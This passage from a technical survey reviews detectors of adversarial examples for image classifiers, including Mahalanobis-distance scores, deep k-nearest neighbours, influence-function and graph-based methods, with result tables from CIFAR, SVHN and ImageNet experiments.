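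This is exactly a softmax classifier with weights $w_c$ and constants $b_c$. If the classes had different covariances, the quadratic terms would not cancel, so the logits would not be linear in the features.

From this, Lee and colleagues infer that the features of a trained softmax classifier "might also follow" class-wise Gaussians. The "might" is necessary because the converse is false. If we multiply all the Gaussian densities by the same positive function $g(f)$ and rescale each to a total probability of 1, $g$ cancels just as the quadratic term did, and the rescaling only shifts the constants $b_c$. The classifier is still softmax, but the features may be nothing like Gaussian. Softmax probabilities depend on how probable the features are under one class relative to another, whereas a detector must measure how probable they are in absolute terms.

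The experimental support has the same weakness. Lee and colleagues classified test images by the nearest class mean in Mahalanobis distance and usually lost little accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet scored 94.13% this way and 93.61% with its softmax layer. The largest loss on the small-image sets was on CIFAR-100, where a DenseNet fell from 77.64% to 74.01%. On ImageNet, an 18-layer ResNet fell from 68.69% to 63.32%. These results show that the means and covariance separate the classes well, but they don't show that the features are Gaussian, because features can be separable without being Gaussian.

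### The input change and the layer scores

Lee and colleagues add two steps to the basic score. Before scoring an input, they change it slightly in the direction that brings its features closer to the nearest class mean $\hat\mu_{\hat c}$:

$$\hat{x} = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x\, d_{\hat c}(x)\right)$$

The formula resembles FGSM, but the step makes the input look cleaner to the detector. This can lower the suspicion scores of both clean and abnormal inputs, so it helps only if the scores of clean inputs fall more. Lee and colleagues support the step with experiments but do not prove that this will happen. They choose $\varepsilon$ from eleven values between 0 and 0.2, including 0, which leaves the input unchanged.

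The other step combines scores from several layers. At the end of each block of layers, the detector averages each channel over all positions in the image, leaving one number per channel. This keeps the covariance matrices small but discards where in the image a feature occurred. Each block's output gets its own class means, covariance and input change, and a logistic regression combines the resulting scores.

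Lee and colleagues measured what each step adds on out-of-distribution inputs, not on attacks. They gave images of house numbers to a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and set the false alarm rate at 5%. The basic score detected 54.51% of the house numbers. Adding the input change raised this to 92.26%, adding the layer scores instead raised it to 91.45%, and adding both raised it to 96.42%, so either step alone brought most of the improvement.

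### Results on four attacks

For the adversarial tests, Lee and colleagues trained a 34-layer ResNet and a 100-layer DenseNet, two common image networks, on each of three image sets. They used 10% of the test images to fit the detectors and the rest to evaluate them. The fitting data included clean, noisy and adversarial images, as in Ma and colleagues' tests.

The table gives the AUROC in per cent. In the first four result columns, the detector was trained and tested on the same attack. In the last three, it was trained on FGSM only.

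| Network and image set | Score | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | CW | BIM (FGSM-tuned) | DeepFool (FGSM-tuned) | CW (FGSM-tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | LID | 98.20 | 99.74 | 85.14 | 80.05 | 94.55 | 70.86 | 71.50 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | 99.94 | 99.78 | 83.41 | 87.31 | 99.51 | 83.42 | 87.95 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | LID | 99.35 | 98.17 | 70.17 | 73.37 | 68.62 | 69.68 | 72.36 |
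| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 99.86 | 99.17 | 77.57 | 87.05 | 98.27 | 75.63 | 86.20 |
| DenseNet, SVHN | LID | 99.35 | 94.87 | 91.79 | 94.70 | 92.21 | 80.14 | 85.09 |
| DenseNet, SVHN | Mahalanobis | 99.85 | 99.28 | 95.10 | 97.03 | 99.12 | 93.47 | 96.95 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | LID | 99.69 | 96.28 | 88.51 | 82.23 | 95.38 | 71.86 | 77.53 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | 99.94 | 99.57 | 91.57 | 95.84 | 98.91 | 78.06 | 93.90 |
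| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | LID | 98.73 | 96.89 | 71.95 | 78.67 | 55.82 | 63.15 | 75.03 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 99.77 | 96.90 | 85.26 | 91.77 | 96.38 | 81.95 | 90.96 |
| ResNet, SVHN | LID | 97.86 | 90.74 | 92.40 | 88.24 | 84.88 | 67.28 | 76.58 |
| ResNet, SVHN | Mahalanobis | 99.62 | 97.15 | 95.73 | 92.15 | 95.39 | 72.20 | 86.73 |

The Mahalanobis score beat LID in 23 of the 24 tests on a known attack and in all 18 tests after tuning on FGSM. It lost only against DeepFool on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet.

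Lee and colleagues label their headline result, for CW on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, in two ways. In the introduction, they report that their method raises the detection rate from 82.9% with LID to 95.8%, with 95% of clean images accepted. The results table lists 82.23% and 95.84% as AUROCs. The AUROC reading is safer because the paper has no table of detection rates for attacks.

The near-perfect figures for FGSM and BIM come from tests with comparatively large perturbations. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.25 for FGSM, 0.26 for BIM and 0.08 for CW. FGSM was also a weak attack, since the network still labelled 23.98% of its images correctly. Perturbation size doesn't fully explain the results, though, because DeepFool had the largest average, 0.36, and was the hardest of the four attacks to detect. DeepFool stops as soon as it crosses the decision boundary, so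 its images may have features close to those of clean images.

The comparison may also understate LID's performance, which was far better against CW on CIFAR-10 in Ma and colleagues' own tests. Lee and colleagues took LID scores only at the ends of blocks. Lorenz and colleagues' results show that the choice of layers can make a difference this large, so that choice could explain some of the Mahalanobis detector's lead.

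#### Tuning on FGSM only

Tuning the Mahalanobis detector on FGSM lowered its AUROC only slightly against BIM and by at most about five and a half points against CW. The effect against DeepFool was less predictable. AUROC fell from 95.73% to 72.20% on the SVHN ResNet and from 91.57% to 78.06% on the CIFAR-10 ResNet.

Lee and colleagues also tuned the detector on FGSM and then tested it on out-of-distribution inputs. For a CIFAR-10 DenseNet, the detection rate for house numbers at a 5% false alarm rate fell only from 90.8% to 89.6%, but for a CIFAR-100 ResNet it fell from 91.9% to 41.9%. Layer weights that work best for attacks can evidently work poorly for other abnormal inputs, even though the underlying score is the same.

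All four attacks ignored the detector. Lee and colleagues' one adaptive test used images that looked like random noise, not slightly altered photographs.

### Does class structure explain the success?

The assumption that all classes share one covariance is implausible for the features of a softmax network. The last layer compares features with class weights by inner products, so a feature vector's label depends largely on its direction and less on its length. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, show the effect in a network trained on MNIST whose final layer has two features. The classes spread outwards from the centre like spokes, so no single covariance fits them all. They therefore ask why the detector works despite the bad fit.

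Their analysis splits the distance into independent directions. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of clean data along the $i$-th principal component, the principal components being perpendicular directions ordered from most to least variance. If $y_i$ is the input's deviation from the mean along that component, then

$$d(x) = \sum_{i} \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

Dividing by $\lambda_i$ makes the distance very sensitive to directions in which clean data hardly vary, like the second coordinate in the two-dimensional example above.

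For a CIFAR-10 ResNet with 512 final features, Kamoi and Kobayashi compared the first nine components with the other 503. A logistic regression on the first nine classified images with 94.1% accuracy, the same as with all 512. Its accuracy on the other 503 was only 20.5%, where guessing would give 10%. But those 503 were better than the first nine for detection. With house numbers as out-of-distribution inputs, their AUROC was 94.05%, about the same as the full score's 93.92%, compared with 88.09% for the first nine.

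Kamoi and Kobayashi saw a similar pattern in FGSM images, which varied more than clean images even along components where clean images barely vary. These components do little to help the network tell classes apart, but an attack disturbs them anyway.

#### A score without classes

If class structure explained the detector's success, removing it should make detection much worse. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested this with what they call the marginal Mahalanobis distance. They fit a single Gaussian to the features of all training images, regardless of label, and measure the distance from the overall mean. They kept the input change and the method of combining layer scores, and reran Lee and colleagues' class-wise score for comparison. Each cell of the table gives two AUROCs in per cent, first for the class-wise score and then for the score without classes. The last three columns again show results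 after tuning on FGSM only.

| Network and image set | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | CW | BIM (FGSM-tuned) | DeepFool (FGSM-tuned) | CW (FGSM-tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 99.9 / 99.9 | 99.8 / 99.8 | 83.4 / 81.1 | 84.9 / 82.3 | 99.5 / 99.2 | 83.2 / 79.3 | 85.7 / 81.2 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 99.9 / 99.9 | 99.3 / 99.2 | 77.6 / 76.9 | 82.7 / 81.6 | 98.7 / 98.1 | 77.0 / 74.3 | 80.2 / 78.7 |
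| DenseNet, SVHN | 99.8 / 99.9 | 99.3 / 99.0 | 95.1 / 92.2 | 96.5 / 95.0 | 99.2 / 98.8 | 94.2 / 90.2 | 96.4 / 93.4 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.6 / 99.6 | 91.4 / 91.0 | 95.9 / 95.8 | 99.0 / 99.5 | 80.6 / 86.2 | 94.3 / 95.5 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 99.8 / 99.8 | 96.7 / 97.7 | 85.3 / 73.5 | 92.0 / 90.4 | 96.4 / 97.1 | 81.9 / 69.8 | 91.0 / 87.5 |
| ResNet, SVHN | 99.6 / 99.6 | 97.1 / 97.2 | 95.7 / 95.2 | 92.2 / 91.9 | 95.8 / 95.3 | 73.9 / 70.2 | 87.9 / 86.2 |

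In 23 of the 24 tests on a known attack, ignoring the classes lowered the AUROC by less than three percentage points, and sometimes not at all. The exception is DeepFool on the CIFAR-100 ResNet, where the AUROC fell from 85.3% to 73.5%. After tuning on FGSM, it fell from 81.9% to 69.8% in the same case. The class labels help there, but Kamoi and Kobayashi don't explain why.

They also removed the nine highest-variance components from the score that doesn't use classes. On known attacks, this changed no AUROC by more than 1.6 points.

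The result is less surprising given that the means of ten classes can differ along at most nine directions, so all ten classes have the same mean in at least 503 of the 512 directions. If most of the evidence of an attack lies in those directions, it hardly matters whether the detector measures from the nearest class mean or from the overall mean.

The detector's good results are therefore weak evidence for the Gaussian model behind it. On most of these attacks, it seems to work by detecting unusual activations along directions in which the features of clean images barely vary.

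### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Low-variance directions can make it harder to detect out-of-distribution inputs that resemble the training data. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, gave CIFAR-10 images to a network trained on CIFAR-100. Both sets contain small photographs of everyday things, but their classes differ. CIFAR-10 images lay clearly further out than CIFAR-100 images in the 120 directions with the most variance. The two sets had similar distances in the remaining directions, and adding those distances to the total obscured the difference.

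Ren and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a simulation. They generated two classes in 1,024 dimensions, with means of −1 and +1 in the first dimension and 0 in all the others, and a standard deviation of 0.25 in every dimension. The abnormal points differed only in the first dimension, where their means were −3 and +3. An abnormal point is therefore about eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean in that dimension, which adds roughly 64 to its squared distance. The other 1,023 dimensions add about 1,023 to every point's squared distance, with a standard deviation of about 45 between points. A difference of 64 is hard to detect with that much variation, and the AUROC was only 83.13%.

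Their remedy, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a Gaussian fitted to all the training data without labels:

$$d^{\mathrm{rel}}_c(x) = d_c(x) - d_0(x), \qquad s^{\mathrm{rel}}(x) = \min_c d^{\mathrm{rel}}_c(x)$$

Here $d_0(x)$ is the distance that Kamoi and Kobayashi use as their whole score. The two distances cancel in directions where the class-wise and overall Gaussians are similar, so the score depends on the directions in which the classes differ. In the simulation, the AUROC rose to 100%.

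On real data the gains were smaller. With networks trained from scratch, the AUROC for spotting CIFAR-10 images among CIFAR-100 images rose from 74.91% with the ordinary distance to 81.01% with the relative one, though the highest softmax probability alone already gave 80.14%. With the two datasets swapped, it rose from 88.49% to 89.71%. On a task with DNA sequences from unfamiliar bacteria, it rose from 53.10% to 68.98%. The benefit sometimes disappeared when Ren and colleagues took a large pre-trained network and trained it further on the task. One such network, a vision transformer, scored 94.42% at spotting CIFAR-10 images with the ordinary distance and 93.09% with the relative one.

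Ren and colleagues' experiments also limit what one can conclude from Kamoi and Kobayashi's work, because class structure matters a great deal for spotting CIFAR-10 images among CIFAR-100 images, even if it matters little for most of the attacks in the table. The score without classes had an AUROC of just 52.88% on that task, barely better than guessing. Ren and colleagues tested no attacks, so their results don't show whether the relative distance would detect adversarial examples better. Kamoi and Kobayashi's results give some reason to doubt that it would, because the subtraction removes much of the signal from the directions in which they found the attacks.

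### Mahalanobis++ and the length of feature vectors

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested the Gaussian assumption on large ImageNet networks. If a class's features were Gaussian in about a thousand dimensions, nearly all of its feature vectors would have almost the same length. In a SwinV2 network, a type of vision transformer, the lengths varied far more than that, both within classes and between them. The class variances also differed from the shared covariance. The average squared relative difference was 0.26, so a class's variance along a given direction was typically off by about half. In a vision transformer trained with a different recipe, this difference was only 0.05, and Müller and Hein report that the Mahalanobis score had worked well for that network in earlier tests.

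The bad fit has a practical consequence. In the SwinV2 network, inputs with short feature vectors got low suspicion scores whether or not they were normal. Plain black or single-colour images produce little activity and therefore short vectors, so the detector often accepted them. Müller and Hein's remedy is to divide each feature vector by its length before computing anything else:

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x) \rVert_2}$$

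They then estimate the means and covariance from the rescaled training features and score new inputs as before. For the SwinV2 network, the squared difference in variance fell from 0.26 to 0.12.

All their detection results concern out-of-distribution inputs. Over 44 networks and five sets of unfamiliar images, rescaling raised the average detection rate from 57.5% to 65.1%, at a false alarm rate of 5%. For the SwinV2 network, it rose from 58.4% to 73.3%. Detection got worse for three of the 44 networks, two of them trained with the recipe that already produced well-behaved features. In 17 further tests with simple synthetic images, a detector failed if it accepted at least 10% of the images as clean. The SwinV2 detector failed ten of these tests before rescaling and none after.

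Lee and colleagues combined scores from different layers to detect attacks. Müller and Hein used only the final features, so their gains may not carry over to adversarial examples.

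## How do nearest-neighbour detectors use the labels of similar training examples?

The LID score uses the distances to nearby examples but not their labels. Deep k-nearest neighbours (DkNN) instead counts the neighbours whose labels disagree with the prediction, however near or far they are. If an attack has made the network call a cat a dog, the neighbours should change from cats to dogs between the first layer and the last, so no single label will match them at every layer.

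### How DkNN scores an input

Papernot and McDaniel use an ordinary trained network without changing its weights. They run every training image through it and store the features from each layer. They also set aside a calibration set of labelled clean images that are not used in training.

For a new input $x$, DkNN finds the $k$ training images at each layer whose features point in the direction most similar to those of $x$, as measured by cosine similarity. An exact search would be slow because early layers can have tens of thousands of activations. Papernot and McDaniel therefore use locality-sensitive hashing, which groups similar vectors in advance so that the search covers only a few candidates.

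Let $\Omega_\lambda$ be the list of the neighbours' labels at layer $\lambda$. For every candidate label $j$, DkNN counts the neighbours that disagree with it:

$$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_{\lambda} \left|\{i \in \Omega_\lambda : i \neq j\}\right|$$

The count means little alone, since even clean images have some neighbours from other classes. DkNN therefore computes the same count for each calibration image, using its true label, and collects the results in a set $A$. The p-value of label $j$ is the share of calibration images that fit their own label as badly as $x$ fits $j$, or worse:

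$$p_j(x) = \frac{\left|\{\alpha \in A : \alpha \ge \alpha(x, j)\}\right|}{|A|}$$

DkNN predicts the label with the largest p-value. This label may differ from the network's own prediction. The largest p-value is the prediction's credibility, which is high when the chosen label fits well. The prediction's confidence is 1 minus the second-largest p-value, so it is high when every other label fits badly.

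Suppose that a network has three layers, that $k = 5$ and that an input has these neighbours:

| Layer | Cats | Dogs | Disagree with "cat" | Disagree with "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 9 | 9 | 6 |

Suppose also that ten calibration images have counts of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8. Two of these are at least 6, so "dog" gets a p-value of 0.2. None is as high as 9, so "cat" gets 0. DkNN predicts "dog" with a credibility of 0.2 and a confidence of 1.

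A confidence of 1 in this doubtful case means only that "cat" fits even worse. An unaltered photograph of a cat might have 14 cats and one dog among its 15 neighbours. "Cat" would then have a count of 1 and a p-value of 0.6, and "dog" would have a count of 14 and a p-value of 0. The confidence is again 1, but the credibility is three times as high. Papernot and McDaniel therefore use credibility to identify suspicious inputs.

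DkNN can sometimes recover the correct label. If the neighbours had been five cats, then four cats and a dog, then five dogs, the counts of neighbours with a different label would be 6 for "cat" and 9 for "dog". DkNN would predict "cat", again with a credibility of 0.2, even though the network's last layer points to "dog".

### What the calibration guarantees

The comparison with calibration images comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that attaches error rates to a classifier's predictions. Suppose that the calibration images and the new input are independent draws from the same distribution. The new input's count for its true label $y$ is then equally likely to take any rank among the calibration counts, if there are no ties. With $n$ calibration images,

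$$P\left(p_y(x) \le \frac{m}{n}\right) \le \frac{m+1}{n+1}$$

for any whole number $m$ from 0 to $n$. Ties can only make the left-hand side smaller.

Credibility is the largest p-value, so it is never lower than the true label's p-value, and the inequality therefore limits the false alarm rate. Papernot and McDaniel used 750 calibration images for MNIST and SVHN. With that many, rejecting every input with a credibility of 0.05 or less would reject at most about 5.1% of clean inputs. With the ten images in the worked case, a threshold of 0.2 could reject up to 3 in 11 clean inputs. These limits are averages over all classes and possible calibration sets, so a difficult class may have more false alarms.

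The guarantee would hold even if the features were useless for recognising attacks, because it implies nothing about the detection rate.

The calibration guarantee also does not cover inputs chosen by an attacker, because they are not drawn from the distribution of clean images. In the worked case, the true label of a clean input would get a p-value of 0 at most 1 time in 11, but an attacker can search for such inputs and produce as many as they like. An attacker can also search for an input whose neighbours support the wrong label, and calibration does not limit how often that search succeeds. Papernot and McDaniel fooled their own DkNN with an attack on its first layer.

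They describe confidence as indicating how likely the prediction is to be correct. This description can mislead even for clean inputs, because a p-value is not the probability that a label is correct.

### Results on clean, unfamiliar and attacked images

Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN on MNIST, SVHN and a set of traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes. They set $k$ to 75 and used small networks with three convolutional layers and one or two fully connected layers. Each cell of the table gives the accuracy of the network alone, then that of DkNN, in per cent.

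| Image set | Clean | FGSM | BIM | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2 / 99.1 | 27.1 / 54.9 | 0.7 / 16.8 | 0.7 / 94.4 |
| SVHN | 90.6 / 90.9 | 9.3 / 28.6 | 4.7 / 17.9 | 4.7 / 80.5 |
| Traffic signs | 93.4 / 93.6 | 12.3 / 22.3 | 6.5 / 13.6 | 3.0 / 74.5 |

DkNN barely changed accuracy on clean images and recovered the correct label for most CW examples. All the attacks were detector-unaware, and this version of CW used $\kappa = 0$, so its images only just crossed the decision boundary. Fewer of their neighbours had the network's wrong label. DkNN was much less able to correct BIM examples, and Papernot and McDaniel suggest that these images take on some characteristics of the wrong class. The CW results may therefore be due as much to the mildness of the attack as to DkNN.

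In the lower layers, the 75 nearest neighbours of an adversarial traffic sign had a wider variety of labels than those of a clean one, which is the difference the method relies on.

DkNN is more useful as a detector than these accuracies suggest, because a detector can reject an input without knowing its correct label. On traffic signs, most adversarial examples had a credibility below 0.5, whereas the softmax probability of the wrong label was often above 0.9 for FGSM and BIM. But a system that rejected everything below 0.5 might also reject up to half of all clean images. Papernot and McDaniel report no AUROC and no detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate, so it's hard to say how well credibility separates adversarial images from clean ones.

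They also tested out-of-distribution inputs, though not for traffic signs. The table compares the average softmax probability of the predicted label with DkNN's average credibility.

| Training set | Unfamiliar inputs | Softmax probability | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Letters A to J | 33% | 6% |
| MNIST | Digits rotated by 45° | 31% | 9% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 images | 52% | 15% |
| SVHN | House numbers rotated by 45° | 33% | 18% |

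The paper's introduction reports that DkNN's credibility on such inputs is below 10%, which is true only for MNIST. Comparing credibility with softmax probability also makes DkNN look somewhat better than it is, because the two measures use different scales. The softmax probability was nearly always above 0.8 for clean test images, while the credibility of clean SVHN images varied across the whole range, so some of them must have had credibilities as low as those of the unfamiliar images.

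Credibility also helped find mistakes in the data. Papernot and McDaniel looked for test images for which DkNN gave high credibility to a label other than the official one. They found several images with wrong or ambiguous labels in MNIST and SVHN, including a house number 5 labelled as a 1.

### DkNN in other researchers' tests

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019) built a detector by feeding DkNN's p-values to a logistic regression. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet, the detector's AUROC ranged from 85.20% to 96.88% across six attacks made without knowledge of the detector.

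Two details of that test fit poorly with the reasoning behind DkNN. Cohen and colleagues used only the last hidden layer because they got very poor results with every layer (they don't give the figures), whereas DkNN was designed to follow an input's neighbours from layer to layer. They also chose $k$ by search, and for most attacks on CIFAR-10 this gave 4,900 neighbours out of 49,000 training images, which is about the number of images in one class. With so many neighbours, the count shows whether the input lies within the cluster of a single class but gives little information about its immediate surroundings.

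DkNN did far worse when Abusnaina, Wu and colleagues tested it in *Adversarial Example Detection Using Latent Neighborhood Graph* (2021). Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was between 51.18% and 70.11% for detector-unaware attacks. The researchers chose the smallest perturbations that still fooled the classifier more than half the time, set $k$ to 200 and took features from every block of the network. Any of these choices might explain the gap. The results suggest at least that DkNN is sensitive to its settings and to the strength of the attack.

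### Influence functions: which training images support the prediction?

The method of Cohen and colleagues, called NNIF, replaces the neighbours' labels with a different question: are the input's nearest neighbours also the training images that did most to produce the prediction? An influence function estimates how the loss on an input $x$ would change if a training image $z$ counted slightly more during training:

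$$I(z, x) = -\nabla_\theta L(x, \theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $L$ is the loss and $H$ is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the weights. A training image is helpful if giving it more weight during training would lower the loss on $x$, and harmful if it would raise the loss.

NNIF finds the $M$ most helpful and the $M$ most harmful training images for an input. It then computes each one's distance from the input in feature space and its rank among the input's neighbours. Cohen and colleagues observed that a clean image's most helpful training images tend to be among its nearest neighbours, while those of an adversarial image are often far away. A logistic regression uses the distances and ranks to distinguish adversarial images from clean ones.

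The table gives the AUROC in per cent for detectors that Cohen and colleagues trained and tested on the same attack. EAD is a variant of CW that also penalises the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels. Here, NNIF uses every layer and DkNN uses the last hidden layer.

| Image set | Detector | FGSM | JSMA | DeepFool | CW | PGD | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DkNN | 87.81 | 95.37 | 95.82 | 96.88 | 86.83 | 85.20 |
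| CIFAR-10 | NNIF | 99.96 | 99.50 | 99.32 | 99.50 | 98.31 | 95.09 |
| CIFAR-100 | DkNN | 93.65 | 83.46 | 76.71 | 93.77 | 73.78 | 78.42 |
| CIFAR-100 | NNIF | 99.96 | 97.50 | 77.17 | 96.51 | 96.60 | 74.86 |
| SVHN | DkNN | 85.24 | 94.61 | 91.13 | 95.15 | 79.07 | 84.77 |
| SVHN | NNIF | 100.00 | 99.76 | 99.06 | 99.59 | 96.18 | 97.40 |

NNIF beat DkNN in 17 of the 18 tests. Most of its signal came from the distances to the helpful images, which alone gave an AUROC of 99.79% against DeepFool on CIFAR-10, compared with 99.82% for all the measurements together. A detector could therefore apply a simple threshold to these distances and omit most of the other measurements.

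Using every layer instead of only the last hidden layer improved detection of the attack used in training but worsened detection of unfamiliar attacks. When Cohen and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 detector on FGSM, the all-layer version scored 99.96% on FGSM and 84.44% on CW, while the last-layer version scored 87.75% and 98.98%. The main results table uses the all-layer version and the main transfer test uses the last-layer version, so no single detector achieved both sets of results.

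NNIF is very slow because it has to compute the influence of every training image on each new input. Even in their own tests, Cohen and colleagues computed this for only a random 10,000 of the 49,000 training images, and they say the method needs to be much faster before anyone can deploy it.

### The latent neighbourhood graph

Abusnaina and colleagues put known adversarial examples among the possible neighbours. Their reference set contains clean images and an attacked copy of each. For a new input, the detector finds its five nearest neighbours in the last hidden layer, then the five nearest neighbours of each of those, and selects from these the nodes of a graph. Every node has a link to the input. Links between the other nodes depend on the Euclidean distance $d(i, j)$ between their features:

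$$A_{i,j} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-t\,d(i, j) + \theta\right)}$$

The detector learns the constants $t$ and $\theta$ during training and applies a threshold to each value to decide whether two nodes are linked. A graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each linked node, then classifies the whole graph as clean or adversarial. It receives the features and links but no class labels, so it can't count conflicting labels as DkNN does.

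When Abusnaina and colleagues trained and tested their detector on the same attack, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 99.88% for FGSM, 91.39% for PGD and 89.74% for CW. For AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, it was 84.03%. Detection took about 1.5 seconds per image.

The graph contributed less than one might expect from the method's name. Without any links, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 was still 99.72% for FGSM, 87.21% for PGD and 87.53% for CW. Among attacks made without knowledge of the detector, the links helped most against CW on ImageNet, raising the AUROC from 77.42% to 86.05%. Adding attacked images to the reference set raised the AUROC for PGD on CIFAR-10 from 85.62% to 91.39% but did not improve it for CW.

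Abusnaina and colleagues trained a detector on CW, and it detected some attacks much better than others. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 98.51% against FGSM but 63.14% against PGD and 58.47% against AutoAttack. These results only partly support their conclusion that a detector trained on CW can robustly detect other attacks. Because the detector learns from examples of one attack, it has the same weakness as the logistic regressions that combine layer scores.

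*GraphRectify* (2026) is about a graph-based way to transfer detectors of adversarial examples from one neural network to another. In *Be Your Own Neighborhood*, He, Yang and colleagues (2024) compare an input with altered copies of itself instead of with neighbouring training examples, and check whether the features and predicted labels agree.

### Searching billions of web images

A neighbour search can also replace the classifier's prediction instead of rejecting the input. In *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search*, Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019) start from the off-manifold hypothesis and try to move an altered image back onto the manifold. They find the image's 50 nearest neighbours in a huge collection of ordinary photographs and average the network's predictions for them. The photographs need no human labels, because the network has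 already classified each one.

Some neighbours belong to none of the classes that the network knows, so Dubey and colleagues give more weight to confident predictions. If $\hat{s}_1 \ge \hat{s}_2 \ge \dots$ are a neighbour's softmax probabilities in descending order, its weight is

$$w = \sum_{m=2}^{21} \left(\hat{s}_1 - \hat{s}_m\right)^3$$

A neighbour with one dominant class gets a large weight, and one with evenly spread probabilities gets almost none.

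They tested the method on ImageNet with PGD perturbations whose $L_2$ norm was 6% of the image's. The attack did not account for the neighbour search. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 in per cent. The attacker made the adversarial images using that same network in the third column and a smaller network in the fourth.

| Image collection | Clean | Attack on the same network | Attack on a smaller network |
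|---|---|---|---|
| No neighbour search | 76.1 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| 1.3 million ImageNet training images | 47.1 | 28.6 | 31.2 |
| 1 billion images with relevant hashtags | 68.1 | 46.2 | 58.7 |
| 50 billion images chosen at random | 67.6 | 42.7 | 49.1 |

The best version restored much of the lost accuracy but lowered accuracy on clean images by eight percentage points. The billion relevant images worked better than the 50 billion random ones, although Dubey and colleagues had to compress the features of the larger collection, which may have lowered its score. In a fairer comparison between collections of equal size, relevant images scored one to four points higher. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the collection doubled.

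Features from later layers usually gave higher accuracy, but accuracy with earlier features fell less as the perturbation grew. Dubey and colleagues suggest that a small change to the image affects early features less, but that these features are also more sensitive to differences unrelated to what the image shows. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, changed the features by running the neighbour search on adversarially trained networks.

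The size of the collection seems to matter for detection too. Abusnaina and colleagues converted the web-scale method into a detector but gave it only 40,000 ImageNet images to search. Against four attacks that did not take the detector into account, its AUROC was between 50.70% and 56.90%, little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

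## How well do the detectors work when the attacker ignores them?

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own detectors. A detector often does worse when developers of a rival detector test it, as LID did against CW on CIFAR-10. Comparisons by other groups are a better guide, although they also mostly use attacks that ignore the detector.

### Eight detectors on four image sets

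*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) tests eight detectors on MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 64 by 64 pixel photographs in 200 classes. It reviews the Mahalanobis detector and several neighbour-based ones, but tests only LID among these.

They trained one classifier per image set, with accuracies from 65% on Tiny-ImageNet to 98.73% on MNIST. They then attacked each classifier in 17 to 19 ways, counting different perturbation budgets separately. The attacker had full access to the classifier but knew nothing about the detector. Each cell of the table gives the average detection rate, then the average false alarm rate, as percentages.

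| Detector | What it uses | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KD+BU | Feature density and dropout uncertainty | 53.0 / 2.3 | 46.3 / 3.9 | 48.7 / 8.6 | 30.6 / 1.9 |
| LID | Distances to neighbours, layer by layer | 76.1 / 1.2 | 67.1 / 10.0 | 58.5 / 10.8 | 45.9 / 8.1 |
| NSS | Statistics of the image's pixels | 77.2 / 0.0 | 47.9 / 6.6 | 54.2 / 0.5 | 44.8 / 21.9 |
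| FS | Change in output after simplifying the image | 94.6 / 5.3 | 43.9 / 5.1 | 35.1 / 5.1 | 28.6 / 5.3 |
| MagNet | Error when an autoencoder rebuilds the image | 78.7 / 0.2 | 10.1 / 0.8 | 40.4 / 0.5 | 1.2 / 0.9 |
| DNR | Confidence of extra classifiers on the features | 67.2 / 10.0 | 27.2 / 10.0 | 34.5 / 10.0 | not tested |
| SFAD | Confidence and agreement of extra classifiers on the features | 90.0 / 10.8 | 51.7 / 10.9 | 49.8 / 11.0 | 35.5 / 16.4 |
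| NIC | Models of clean features in each layer and between layers | 99.8 / 10.1 | 78.7 / 10.1 | 85.7 / 10.0 | 100.0 / 10.1 |

LID had the second-highest detection rate on three image sets but only the sixth-highest on MNIST. The detectors' false alarm rates differ too much to rank them strictly, and LID's was very low on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, four detectors had false alarm rates of about 10%, and among these NIC detected the most attacks, followed by LID. NIC also detected every attack on Tiny-ImageNet, where all the others struggled, and a result that uniform should be checked independently.

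Detection rates varied widely around these averages. On CIFAR-10, LID detected 99.22% of PGD examples, with a false alarm rate of 0.26%, when the attack could change each pixel by up to 16 of its 255 brightness levels. It detected none of the examples from the weakest PGD attack, which limited the sum of the changes instead. On Tiny-ImageNet, LID flagged no images, clean or adversarial, for five of the 17 attacks.

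The ranking changes again when the attacker sees only the classifier's outputs. Against four such attacks on CIFAR-10, SFAD detected 93.0% on average, LID 88.8% and NIC 58.2%. On SVHN, SFAD was still first, but LID fell to sixth with 68.0%, behind the density and uncertainty detector at 77.1%.

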